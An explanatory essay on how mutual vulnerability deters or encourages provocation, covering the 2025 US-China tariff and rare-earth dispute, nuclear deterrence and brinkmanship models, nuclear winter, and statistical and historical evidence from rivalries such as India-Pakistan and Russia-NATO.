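Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of economic ties to coerce other countries "weaponized interdependence". It works best for a country that controls something others can't quickly replace. The United States controls much of the technology for making advanced computer chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines.

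In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries. Investors sold American government bonds, and on 9 April he suspended most of the increases for 90 days, remarking that people in the bond market had been getting "a little queasy". Here investors did hold a government back. They were losing money every day, they could all see why, and Trump could stop the losses by reversing his decision. But on the same day he raised the tariffs on China further, and they soon reached 145%.

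China answered with its own tariffs and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some car makers had to stop production because they lacked magnets. The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, but each soon accused the other of breaking it. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, ethane and jet engine parts, and lifted these restrictions after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

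This happened again in the autumn. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which would have covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its newest restrictions for a year.

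In this dispute, each government used the other's dependence to put pressure on it, but dependence also restrained them both. Each provoked the other because it expected the other to give way, and both drew back once they saw how much damage the other could do. Dependence was a stronger restraint here than in Russia's case, perhaps because the damage came quickly and neither side could find other suppliers in time. A tariff or a licensing requirement is also much easier to withdraw than an invading army.

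Each threat, however, gives the other side a reason to become less dependent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. China has been pushing its technology companies to use Chinese chips. In January 2026 Washington eased its rules on selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, partly in the hope of keeping Chinese firms reliant on American technology. If both countries find substitutes, each will have less to fear from the other's export controls and less to lose by provoking it.

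## How is the threat of mutual nuclear destruction supposed to prevent provocation?

A country that depends on a rival's goods can find other suppliers more easily than it can escape the rival's nuclear missiles. If two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither can expect to gain from an all-out nuclear war. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction. It gives both sides a very strong reason not to start such a war, but a much less certain reason to avoid smaller provocations.

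### Why the ability to strike back matters

In the 1950s many people believed that war had become almost impossible simply because both superpowers had nuclear weapons. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer compared them to scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, objected that weapons don't deter an attack that would destroy them on the ground. A journalist had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving such an attack, even if all ten stood far apart in extremely strong shelters.

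Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter lists six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must be safe and affordable to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defences and destroy targets that may have shelters. If each of 100 weapons has an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, about 33 will destroy their targets on average. If the enemy cuts the chance at just one hurdle to 1%, the average falls below one. Missile submarines are likely to survive an attack because they are hard to find, but Wohlstetter warned that getting orders to them could be difficult.

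Suppose a country would gain 50 by destroying its rival's forces and lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated.

| Chance of retaliation | Expected loss | Value of a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (certain) | 1,000 | −950 |
| 80% (likely) | 800 | −750 |
| 10% | 100 | −50 |
| 0% (impossible) | 0 | +50 |

Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack, because striking first is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 5%. But Wohlstetter points out that a government compares the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting. If it expected to lose 100 by waiting, perhaps because a defeat abroad could set off a revolt at home, it would rather strike even with a 10% chance of retaliation, since its expected loss would then be 50.

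Wohlstetter feared that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s. His fear proved too pessimistic, partly because Soviet missile forces at first grew more slowly than many Americans expected. American satellites found only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961. But his distinction between having weapons and being able to strike back with them doesn't depend on his forecast.

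Schelling examined the danger that a country might strike first because it fears being attacked. Neither side has that reason to strike if both have a secure second-strike capability, meaning that each could retaliate even after a nuclear attack. Leaders are also in more personal danger than in most wars, since an enemy would probably aim some of its first missiles at their capital.

### Why would anyone carry out the threat?

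Suppose B seizes a border town that is worth 10 to A. If A responds with an all-out nuclear attack, B will retaliate and A will lose 1,000. If A does nothing, it loses only the town. B can work this out, so it has little reason to believe a threat of nuclear war over the town. Even if B launched an all-out attack, A would gain nothing by retaliating, because destroying B's cities wouldn't bring back A's.

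The threat of mutual nuclear destruction has a credibility problem. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, observes that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out harms whoever made them or is irrational. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why the arsenals of two countries that can destroy each other don't cancel each other out.

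The problem is less serious for an all-out attack. In the example above, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to make a first strike not worthwhile, and few leaders would count on a rival not to retaliate after they had destroyed its cities. If the border town is also worth 10 to B, a 1% chance of nuclear war is enough to deter B from taking it, but A still needs a believable way to create that chance.

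A government can make its threat more believable by taking the decision to retaliate out of its leader's hands. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy attacked. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a less extreme system, Perimeter, which would let officers in a bunker order a launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have done much to deter anyone. Automatic or delegated retaliation also increases the danger of an accident, and no government would want a conflict over a border town to trigger it.

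A might also fight for the town to protect its reputation, so that rivals will believe its threats when more is at stake. This is a plausible reason to send troops but a poor reason to start an all-out nuclear war, because the reputation would be of little use to A afterwards.

Another answer is to prepare limited options, such as a nuclear strike on one military base. A is more likely to carry out a threat that isn't suicidal. But B can hit one of A's bases in return, and A must then decide whether to go further. Threatening a smaller strike is more believable, but it gives B less to fear.

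Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance. When A sends troops to the border town, neither government wants a nuclear war, but the fighting could still lead to one through an accident, a false warning or a local commander's mistake. History News Network describes two people chained together at the edge of a cliff, one of whom will win a large prize when the other gives in. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can dance closer and closer to the edge and win if he is willing to take a greater risk of falling than the other.

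In the same way, A can't believably threaten to lose 1,000 for the sake of a town worth 10, but it can believably run a 0.5% risk of doing so, because its expected loss is then only 5. This depends on the danger being real, since neither government could exploit the chance of an accident if both had perfect control over their forces. Powell notes that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that a crisis could get out of control in this way, though later research on nuclear accidents and military command has supplied much of it.

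### How brinkmanship works

Brinkmanship is deliberately raising a risk that neither side fully controls to make the other side yield first. A party stays in a crisis for another round if the value of the prize times the chance that its rival will yield is greater than the loss from disaster times the added risk of it.

If the prize is worth 10 and the rival has a 60% chance of yielding, a party's expected gain from staying is 6. If disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, an added risk of 0.5% gives an expected loss of 5, so the party stays. At 1%, the expected loss is 10, so it gives way. The most added risk it will accept for another round is 0.6%.

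As a crisis goes on, each side learns that the other is more determined than it had thought. Suppose that the added risk also grows with each round:

| Round | A's estimate of the chance that B yields | A's expected gain | Added risk | A's expected loss | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6 | 0.2% | 2 | Stay |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 0.4% | 4 | Stay |
| 3 | 40% | 4 | 0.6% | 6 | Yield |

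By the time A yields, both sides have run a total risk of about 0.6%, and B gets the prize. Powell compares this to an auction in which the loser pays as well as the winner. Each side's "bid" is the risk it is willing to run, but both run only the lower of the two risks, because the crisis ends when the less determined side drops out. If A had known from the start that B would hold out longer, it would have yielded at once. In Powell's model, therefore, a crisis occurs only if it is unclear which side is more determined.

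Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk it would run if it were sure to prevail by running it:

resolve = (value of winning + cost of yielding) ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

The formula comes from comparing the expected result of running the risk with the loss from yielding. Suppose winning is worth 10 to both A and B, but A loses nothing by yielding, while B loses 10.

| Cost of disaster to each side | A's resolve | B's resolve |
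|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A disaster ten times worse makes both sides about ten times more cautious, but B still has twice A's resolve. If both know this, A gives way whether or not the disaster is worse. With greater shared exposure, B can still get what it wants, but by threatening a smaller risk of disaster.

States usually run much less risk than their resolve would allow. In one of Powell's examples, which uses numbers chosen only for illustration, each state believes there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding out longer would make victory more likely but not certain. Even a 1.5% risk adds up if crises are frequent, and ten of them would carry a 14% chance of disaster.

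The same reasoning suggests that a country may act more dangerously if it becomes less exposed. If missile defences reduced the expected loss from disaster from 1,000 to 500, the party in the first example would accept an added risk of 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Powell concludes that unless American missile defences were extremely effective, they would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely. He expects this even if American leaders judge their defences correctly, because the added protection would give those leaders good reason to press harder in a crisis.

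In the simplified example with rounds, A looks only one round ahead, loses nothing by yielding, and treats B's chance of yielding as given, though B is making the same calculation about A. Powell's model includes what a state loses by yielding and both sides' beliefs, but each state chooses only when to quit.

In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) also lets the challenger choose how much military power to use. Using more power brings more risk, and a challenger uses less when the defender is likely to be more determined. Real leaders must also guess how large the risks are. In the first example, a leader who mistakes a 5% risk for a 0.5% risk will stay in a crisis, accepting an expected loss of 50 for an expected gain of 6.

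### Does a nuclear stalemate encourage small provocations?

A large attack on a nuclear-armed rival is much more likely to end in disaster than a small one. If disaster would cost the attacker 1,000, its choices might look like this:

| Provocation | Gain | Added risk of nuclear war | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invading the rival's ally | 50 | 10% | 100 | Holds back |
| Seizing a border town | 10 | 0.5% | 5 | Goes ahead |
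| Arming rebels | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | Goes ahead |

An attacker may also get much of what it wants through several small moves instead of one large one. Taking five towns one at a time would gain it 50 at a total risk of about 2.5%, or an expected loss of 25. The victim may decide that no single town is worth a crisis, even if all five together would be.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that when the nuclear balance is more stable, peace at lower levels of violence is less stable. If neither side expects a conflict to become nuclear, both can fight more safely with other weapons. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes a long-standing concern that stability based on mutual vulnerability can have this effect. Powell included the paradox in his 2015 model, in which a less stable nuclear balance means the risk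 of disaster rises more sharply as a state uses more military power.

Jervis and Kenneth Waltz were more hopeful. Jervis thought the fear of nuclear war would restrain leaders even from much smaller conflicts, because they could not be confident that a small conflict would stay small. Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make their owners more cautious in general, because even a slight chance of destruction outweighs most of what they could win.

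The two views lead to different expectations about provocations below the level of war:

| | Snyder | Jervis and Waltz |
|---|---|---|
| Border clashes and support for rebels | More common once both arsenals are secure | Less common, because any clash could grow |
| A clash that has already begun | Either side may try to win it with conventional forces | Both sides try to end it quickly |
| Making secure arsenals still more secure | Encourages small provocations | Changes little |

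Much of this disagreement is about the size of the added risk. In the example, arming rebels is worthwhile at an added risk of 0.1%, but not above 0.3%. Nobody can measure such small risks directly, so the disagreement is hard to settle by theory alone. The historical record, examined in the next section, is a better test.

Leaders may make small provocations even when they don't feel safe from nuclear war. A state with a weaker army may provoke a stronger rival because the conflict could become nuclear, expecting the rival to be too afraid to hit back with its full strength. If this is the motive, reducing the danger of escalation would make provocation less attractive, whereas in Snyder's account it would make provocation more attractive.

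### Would an attacker ruin itself?

Research on nuclear winter suggests that a nuclear attack could destroy the attacker even if nobody retaliated. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot and the air around it, and the rising air would lift the soot higher and keep it up for years. Less sunlight would reach the ground, temperatures would fall, and harvests could fail around the world.

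*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes the astrophysicist Carl Sagan's conclusion in the 1980s that smoke from Soviet cities could threaten American survival even if the United States destroyed the Soviet Union and suffered little retaliation. Scientists have since called this "self-assured destruction", and it resembles Conitzer's candles in that one party's act can ruin both.

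In principle, the risk of a climate disaster that also harms the attacker should deter a first strike better than a threat of retaliation does. Nobody has to decide to carry it out, so there is no credibility problem, and the victim's forces don't need to survive. In the earlier example, a first strike was worth 50 if retaliation was impossible. If the attack also had a 50% chance of causing a climate disaster, with a loss of 1,000 to the attacker, it would be worth −450. The climate risk should matter most when the victim has few or no nuclear weapons, because it adds much less to the expected loss of an attacker that already expects devastating retaliation.

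Nuclear winter could also make the threat of retaliation less believable. If the victim responded by burning the attacker's cities, it would add to the smoke over its own survivors. And an attacker that took the danger seriously might choose targets that would produce little smoke, such as ships or remote missile bases. Fear of nuclear winter is therefore a reason not to burn many cities, but not a reason to avoid every use of nuclear weapons.

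Scientists disagree about how severe the cooling would be. According to Ross, later studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but still found that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic for the climate. University and civilian government scientists returned to the subject in 2007 and found that even with today's smaller arsenals, a war between the United States and Russia could cool the earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age did. A war between India and Pakistan would cause less cooling, but one study suggested it could significantly reduce rice production in China for a decade.

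Many critics of the nuclear winter theory have worked at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argued that the uncertainties were too great to know whether nuclear war would cool the climate, though he didn't directly deny that it could. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires from a regional nuclear war and found that little of the soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. Alan Robock, a leading nuclear winter researcher, and his colleagues replied that the simulation used an area with too little to burn.

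Ross sides with the university scientists and points out that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. This is a reason to examine the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show that their simulations are wrong. Ross acknowledges that many of the university scientists also had political reasons for studying the subject.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one nuclear detonations. Its committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the effects of each scenario. It found major uncertainties about how much would burn in a modern city, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the smoke would rise. Ross reports that the studies the committee reviewed largely agree that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot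 reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

A leader doesn't need to be certain of nuclear winter to be deterred by it. If the gain is 50 and the possible loss is 1,000, any chance of that loss above 5% should be enough. But the leader has to know about the danger and take it into account. Ross writes that the US Defense Department's assessments cover only the immediate military effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. A president who relied on them alone would see no climate risk to his own country from a first strike.

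## Have nuclear-armed rivals provoked each other less?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent criticism of nuclear deterrence theory, describes even conventional war between nuclear-armed states as exceedingly rare. Smaller provocations have been much more common. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, fought each other in 1999, and had military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025.

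### Counting wars and clashes

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, a 2009 article by the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus, compares every pair of states in the world, year by year. It reports that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that such pairs take more risks in smaller disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one state has them, both disputes and wars become more likely.

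Rauchhaus's estimate of how much nuclear weapons reduce the chance of war was too large to believe. *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward 2017) reports his 95% confidence interval, in which two states without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as two states with them. His data contained no wars between two nuclear states, and because any other rate is infinitely higher than zero, an ordinary regression can't produce a sensible number. Bell and Miller (2013) found a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

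*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) repeated the analysis with a method that can handle events missing from the data. It found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They are also no more prone to small clashes, once the comparison allows for how often they clashed before they had nuclear weapons.

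Much depends on the 1999 war between India and Pakistan near Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir. Researchers usually call a conflict a war if it kills at least 1,000 people in battle, and Kargil was close to that line. Steward says that a difference of only about 100 deaths decides how to classify it, and gives Bell and Miller's estimates both ways:

| Kargil counts as | Likelihood of war between two non-nuclear states, relative to two nuclear states | 95% confidence interval |
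|---|---|---|
| A smaller clash | 1.6 times as high | 0.09 to 30 times |
| A war | 0.47 times as high | 0.08 to 3 times |

In the first row, nuclear weapons seem to make war less likely, and in the second, more likely, but both intervals are wide enough to allow either conclusion. Bell and Miller's result is therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons make no difference to war. Like Kargil, the Korean War is a doubtful case. The National Interest's *Kargil Catastrophe* reports that Soviet pilots fought American jets there, when both countries already had nuclear weapons, and that both governments kept quiet about it to avoid raising tensions.

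The estimates are so uncertain because there are few cases. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) uses 566,221 yearly observations of pairs of countries between 1954 and 2010. Only 1,115 of these, or 0.2%, are of two nuclear states. They come from 44 pairs, 25 of which had no military conflict in that period. Some of the 44, such as Britain and France, are allies.

Most of the useful evidence comes from four pairs of rivals: the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States and China, the Soviet Union and China, and India and Pakistan. Together they account for 172 yearly observations. If rivals like these would have had a 2% chance of war each year without nuclear weapons, the chance of no war in 172 observations would be only 3%, so a record without war would be good evidence that the weapons helped. If Kargil counts as a war, the comparison is with the chance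 of at most one war, which is 14%. If the yearly chance without the weapons would have been only 0.5%, the chance of no war is 42%, and a record without war would be only weak evidence that they helped.

Bailo and Goldsmith try to make a fairer comparison by matching each of three rivalries with a weighted average of other pairs of countries that had a similar record of conflict before both rivals had nuclear weapons. Afterwards, India and Pakistan clashed more than their comparison group, China and India clashed less, and North Korea and the United States clashed no more. The first two results fit Powell's model of brinkmanship, in which a weaker but more determined state, such as Pakistan over Kashmir, has the most to gain from a danger of escalation. The model implies that North Korea should have behaved like Pakistan. It didn't, but the data cover only a few years after it acquired nuclear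 weapons.

Studies of how other countries treat nuclear states give more support to deterrence. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, although crises were about as frequent. Bell and Miller had found that nuclear states have more small clashes with non-nuclear ones, apparently because the nuclear states extend their interests to new places. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyses their data and finds this result fragile. It finds firmer evidence that other states are less likely to start disputes with a nuclear-armed one.

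All these counts may miss a common kind of provocation. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that the results are mixed because researchers have neglected indirect conflict. In the 1980s, for example, the United States armed Afghan rebels who were fighting Soviet troops, without sending its own soldiers to fight.

### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

A nuclear state might provoke others by demanding concessions under threat of force. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, collected more than 200 such threats from between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing what a state wants, and that a state using them as punishment would itself suffer too much. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power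 of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, gives success rates of 20% for nuclear states and 32% for others. Even against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time. But the 20% rests on just ten successes, so judging success differently in a few cases could change it considerably.

Disputes that reach the point of a threat are also a misleading sample of all disputes. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes, and in 60 of them the other side gives way before anyone makes a threat. If 8 of the other 40 opponents then yield to a threat, the state's threats succeed 20% of the time, yet it gets its way in 68 of the 100 disputes. Downes and Glaser make a similar objection in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. When both sides could have backed out earlier but didn't, they are likely to be well matched, so nobody can predict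 which will win. A nuclear advantage should help more if the threat takes the target by surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear threats at 30%.

### Cuba and the Ussuri River

The Cuban missile crisis followed provocations by both sides. The United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and placed nuclear missiles in Turkey. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to protect the island and partly to make up for the much larger American arsenal. He hoped to have them ready before Kennedy found out.

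Both leaders became more cautious after American planes photographed the missile sites. Kennedy's military advisers urged an attack, but he ordered a naval blockade, and Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back. On 27 October Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy decided against the air strike he had planned for such an event. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey. An invasion would have been more dangerous than Kennedy realised. Steward notes that the Soviet forces probably had short-range nuclear weapons in place to use against it.

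Also on 27 October, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, but a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him. The story became public only decades later, and other submariners have disputed parts of it.

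In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia seven months earlier, and China's leaders probably wanted to discourage Soviet pressure. They were provoking a far stronger rival. China had first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and had few means of delivering one. Soviet forces hit back that month and again in August, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites. Neither side tried to invade the other, and China agreed to talks in the autumn. Even so, many of China's leaders left Beijing because they still feared a surprise attack.

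It is hard to say how much China's small arsenal restrained Moscow, because a Soviet strike might have missed a few weapons but would also have meant war with a country of about 800 million people. Good Authority, a political science blog, notes that both superpowers had earlier considered attacking China's nuclear programme to stop Mao from getting the bomb, and that Chinese foreign policy arguably became less ambitious once he had it. The border clashes fit poorly with that second point, and Bailo and Goldsmith find that conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose substantially after 1964 and subsided only after two decades.

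### India and Pakistan

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani troops secretly occupied posts near Kargil on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. A few generals had planned the operation, and accounts differ on how much Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew. India fought for weeks to retake the posts but kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line. In July President Clinton pressed Sharif to withdraw. According to some sources cited by The Diplomat (2019), Clinton surprised Sharif with evidence that Pakistan was readying its nuclear arsenal, but that evidence remains heavily contested.

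India showed restraint at Kargil despite having the stronger army, which the political scientist Sumit Ganguly credits to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He doubts that concern for foreign opinion would have been enough to restrain the government, because the Indian public was angry and an election was coming. *Nuclear Stability* (2008) concludes that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping both Kargil and the 2001–02 crisis from becoming full-scale wars. Ganguly's colleague Paul Kapur instead quotes V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, who said the country's leaders wanted international support. *Conditional restraint*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, also argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence.

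Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't settle the question. The two explanations also overlap, since both countries' nuclear weapons made foreign governments especially worried about Kargil.

Scholars also disagree about whether its nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to start the fighting. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, in War on the Rocks, argues that they didn't, even though Pakistan had tested them only a year before. It responds to Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, who think the weapons made Pakistan pursue its existing aims more vigorously for a time, without success.

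India has become less restrained since then. After militant attacks that it blamed on Pakistan, it sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed a site deeper inside Pakistan in 2019. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it called terrorist bases, and the two countries exchanged missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

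India's targets included the Noor Khan air base, near Pakistan's military headquarters. According to ABP Live's *India Hit Sites Linked to Pakistan's Nuclear Program During Operation Sindoor* (2026), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, believes that several of the air bases and missile sites India hit had some connection with Pakistan's nuclear forces. SIPRI also found that neither side turned the fighting into a nuclear crisis.

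The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, explained an apparent strike on the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan may have a nuclear facility. He said that India had sent out a munition that circles in search of radars, and that it may have come down there by accident after failing to find one. Pakistani officers would have had no way of knowing this at the time.

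Chauhan also said that India was determined to strike last, and that it had approved an attack on another base even after Pakistan got in touch about talks. Neither side could have stopped if Pakistan had also insisted on striking last.

The 2025 fighting partly supports both sides of the debate over small provocations. India attacked a nuclear-armed rival's air bases, as Snyder would expect, but the two sides stopped within four days and neither sent an army across the border, which is closer to what Jervis predicted. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, expects nuclear weapons to keep preventing all-out war, but not further terrorist attacks and reprisals. SIPRI now estimates that India keeps 12 of its 190 warheads deployed in peacetime, the first time the institute has counted any Indian warheads as deployed. Keeping warheads deployed could leave leaders less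 time to correct a mistake in the next crisis.

### Russia, NATO and the war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally bound to defend it. The United States and its NATO allies sent Ukraine weapons, money and intelligence, but did not send troops to fight. In March 2022 they refused to enforce a no-fly zone, because that would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. President Joe Biden said a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. In 1991, by contrast, the United States had led a large army to drive Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, out of Kuwait.

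Russia was careful too. It repeatedly threatened NATO but did not openly bomb the depots in Poland through which weapons reached Ukraine. It had reasons besides the nuclear risk to leave NATO alone, since its army was fully occupied in Ukraine and NATO's conventional forces were much stronger.

NATO governments tested Russia's limits gradually. They sent Ukraine longer-range rockets in 2022 and promised it Western tanks in early 2023. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Each step added less risk than taking them all at once would have, and the lack of Russian nuclear retaliation made the next one look safer. Russia also acted more boldly. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied targeting Poland.

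Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian territory. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with conventional weapons. A nuclear strike would have risked bringing NATO into the war and losing the support of China and India, while gaining little on the battlefield.

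Fear of a wider war didn't prevent accidents. In September 2022, a Russian fighter fired a missile near a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical fault, and Britain publicly accepted that explanation. The BBC later reported that the pilot had misunderstood an order and believed he had permission to shoot the plane down.

### Near-accidents and luck

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed about 120 km inside Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

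We could read these cases as evidence of luck, since Petrov might have believed his instruments and the Indian missile might have hit a city during a crisis. But the people who hesitated also knew how much harm a mistake could do. Fear of nuclear war may discourage people from acting on a false alarm, as well as from starting a war deliberately.

If luck explains part of the record, the absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence that deterrence works. Here is the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war at different levels of risk, assuming that the risk is the same each year:

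| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war make a yearly risk of 10% almost impossible to believe, but they are quite compatible with a risk of 1%. Someone who began by thinking that 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now put the chance of 0.1% being right at only 67%. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is a 55% chance of a nuclear war in the next 80 years.

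Steward makes the same point about crises. He counts three in which nuclear war was a serious possibility: the Cuban missile crisis, the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Kargil war. If each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, there would be a 73% chance that none did, so three crises are too few to distinguish a 10% risk from one close to zero.

The same problem applies to large conventional wars, which were rare even before 1945. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset says there is not very firm statistical support for the belief that the long peace since the Second World War will last.

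### What kept the peace?

Supporters of deterrence can point out that nuclear states often fight wars, but rarely against each other. Steward calculates that they have taken part in 19.8% of the world's wars since 1946, though on average they made up only 3.75% of its countries. He finds only one war with nuclear states on opposite sides, the Kargil war between India and Pakistan. These two countries provide a useful comparison because they had the same quarrel before and after they acquired nuclear weapons. They fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, but only the limited one at Kargil since their nuclear tests in 1998. The comparison is imperfect because they had already gone 27 years without a war before the tests, and Pakistan probably had nuclear weapons for only the last few of those years.

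The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the peace between the superpowers. He thought the memory of the Second World War was enough to make another one unthinkable, and that both superpowers were fairly satisfied with what they had. He compared nuclear and conventional war to falls from the fiftieth floor and the fifth, because the first is worse but hardly anyone who enjoys life would choose either.

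The memory of the First World War did not prevent the second. Mueller replies that it did make most Europeans unwilling to fight, and that Hitler was a rare exception. But another such leader could appear, which is one reason to think that nuclear weapons might matter. A leader may hope to win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, as Hitler did against France in 1940, but he can't expect victory over an army to save him from ruin if the enemy's missiles survive.

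During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev warned Kennedy of thermonuclear war in his letters. This shows that he feared nuclear war, but not what he would have done if the worst possibility had been another conventional world war. The superpowers had a strong reason to avoid a war that would ruin both, and Mueller and the supporters of deterrence disagree about how much nuclear weapons added to that reason.

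Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that leaders of nuclear states had reason to keep competing even if each side could already destroy the other, because a secure second-strike capability is hard to achieve and a rival's new technology can take it away. During the Cold War, the United States built missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet ones in their silos, and its navy tracked Soviet missile submarines. Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that domestic politics affected how hard each country competed.

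This is good evidence that leaders did not regard nuclear stalemate as permanent. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2023) describes a "nuclear competition school", whose members think that a state with a favourable nuclear balance can expect to lose less in a nuclear war. If its leaders believe this, they have less reason for restraint. But a government may also seek an advantage to protect itself in case deterrence fails, without intending to provoke anyone.

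It is also unclear whether nuclear superiority helps a state win disputes. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 26 cases between 1946 and 2001 and found that it did. Higgins shows in *Survivability Not Superiority* that this result does not hold under reasonable changes to how the disputes are coded and analysed.

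## Do people hold back in experiments when everyone can lose everything?
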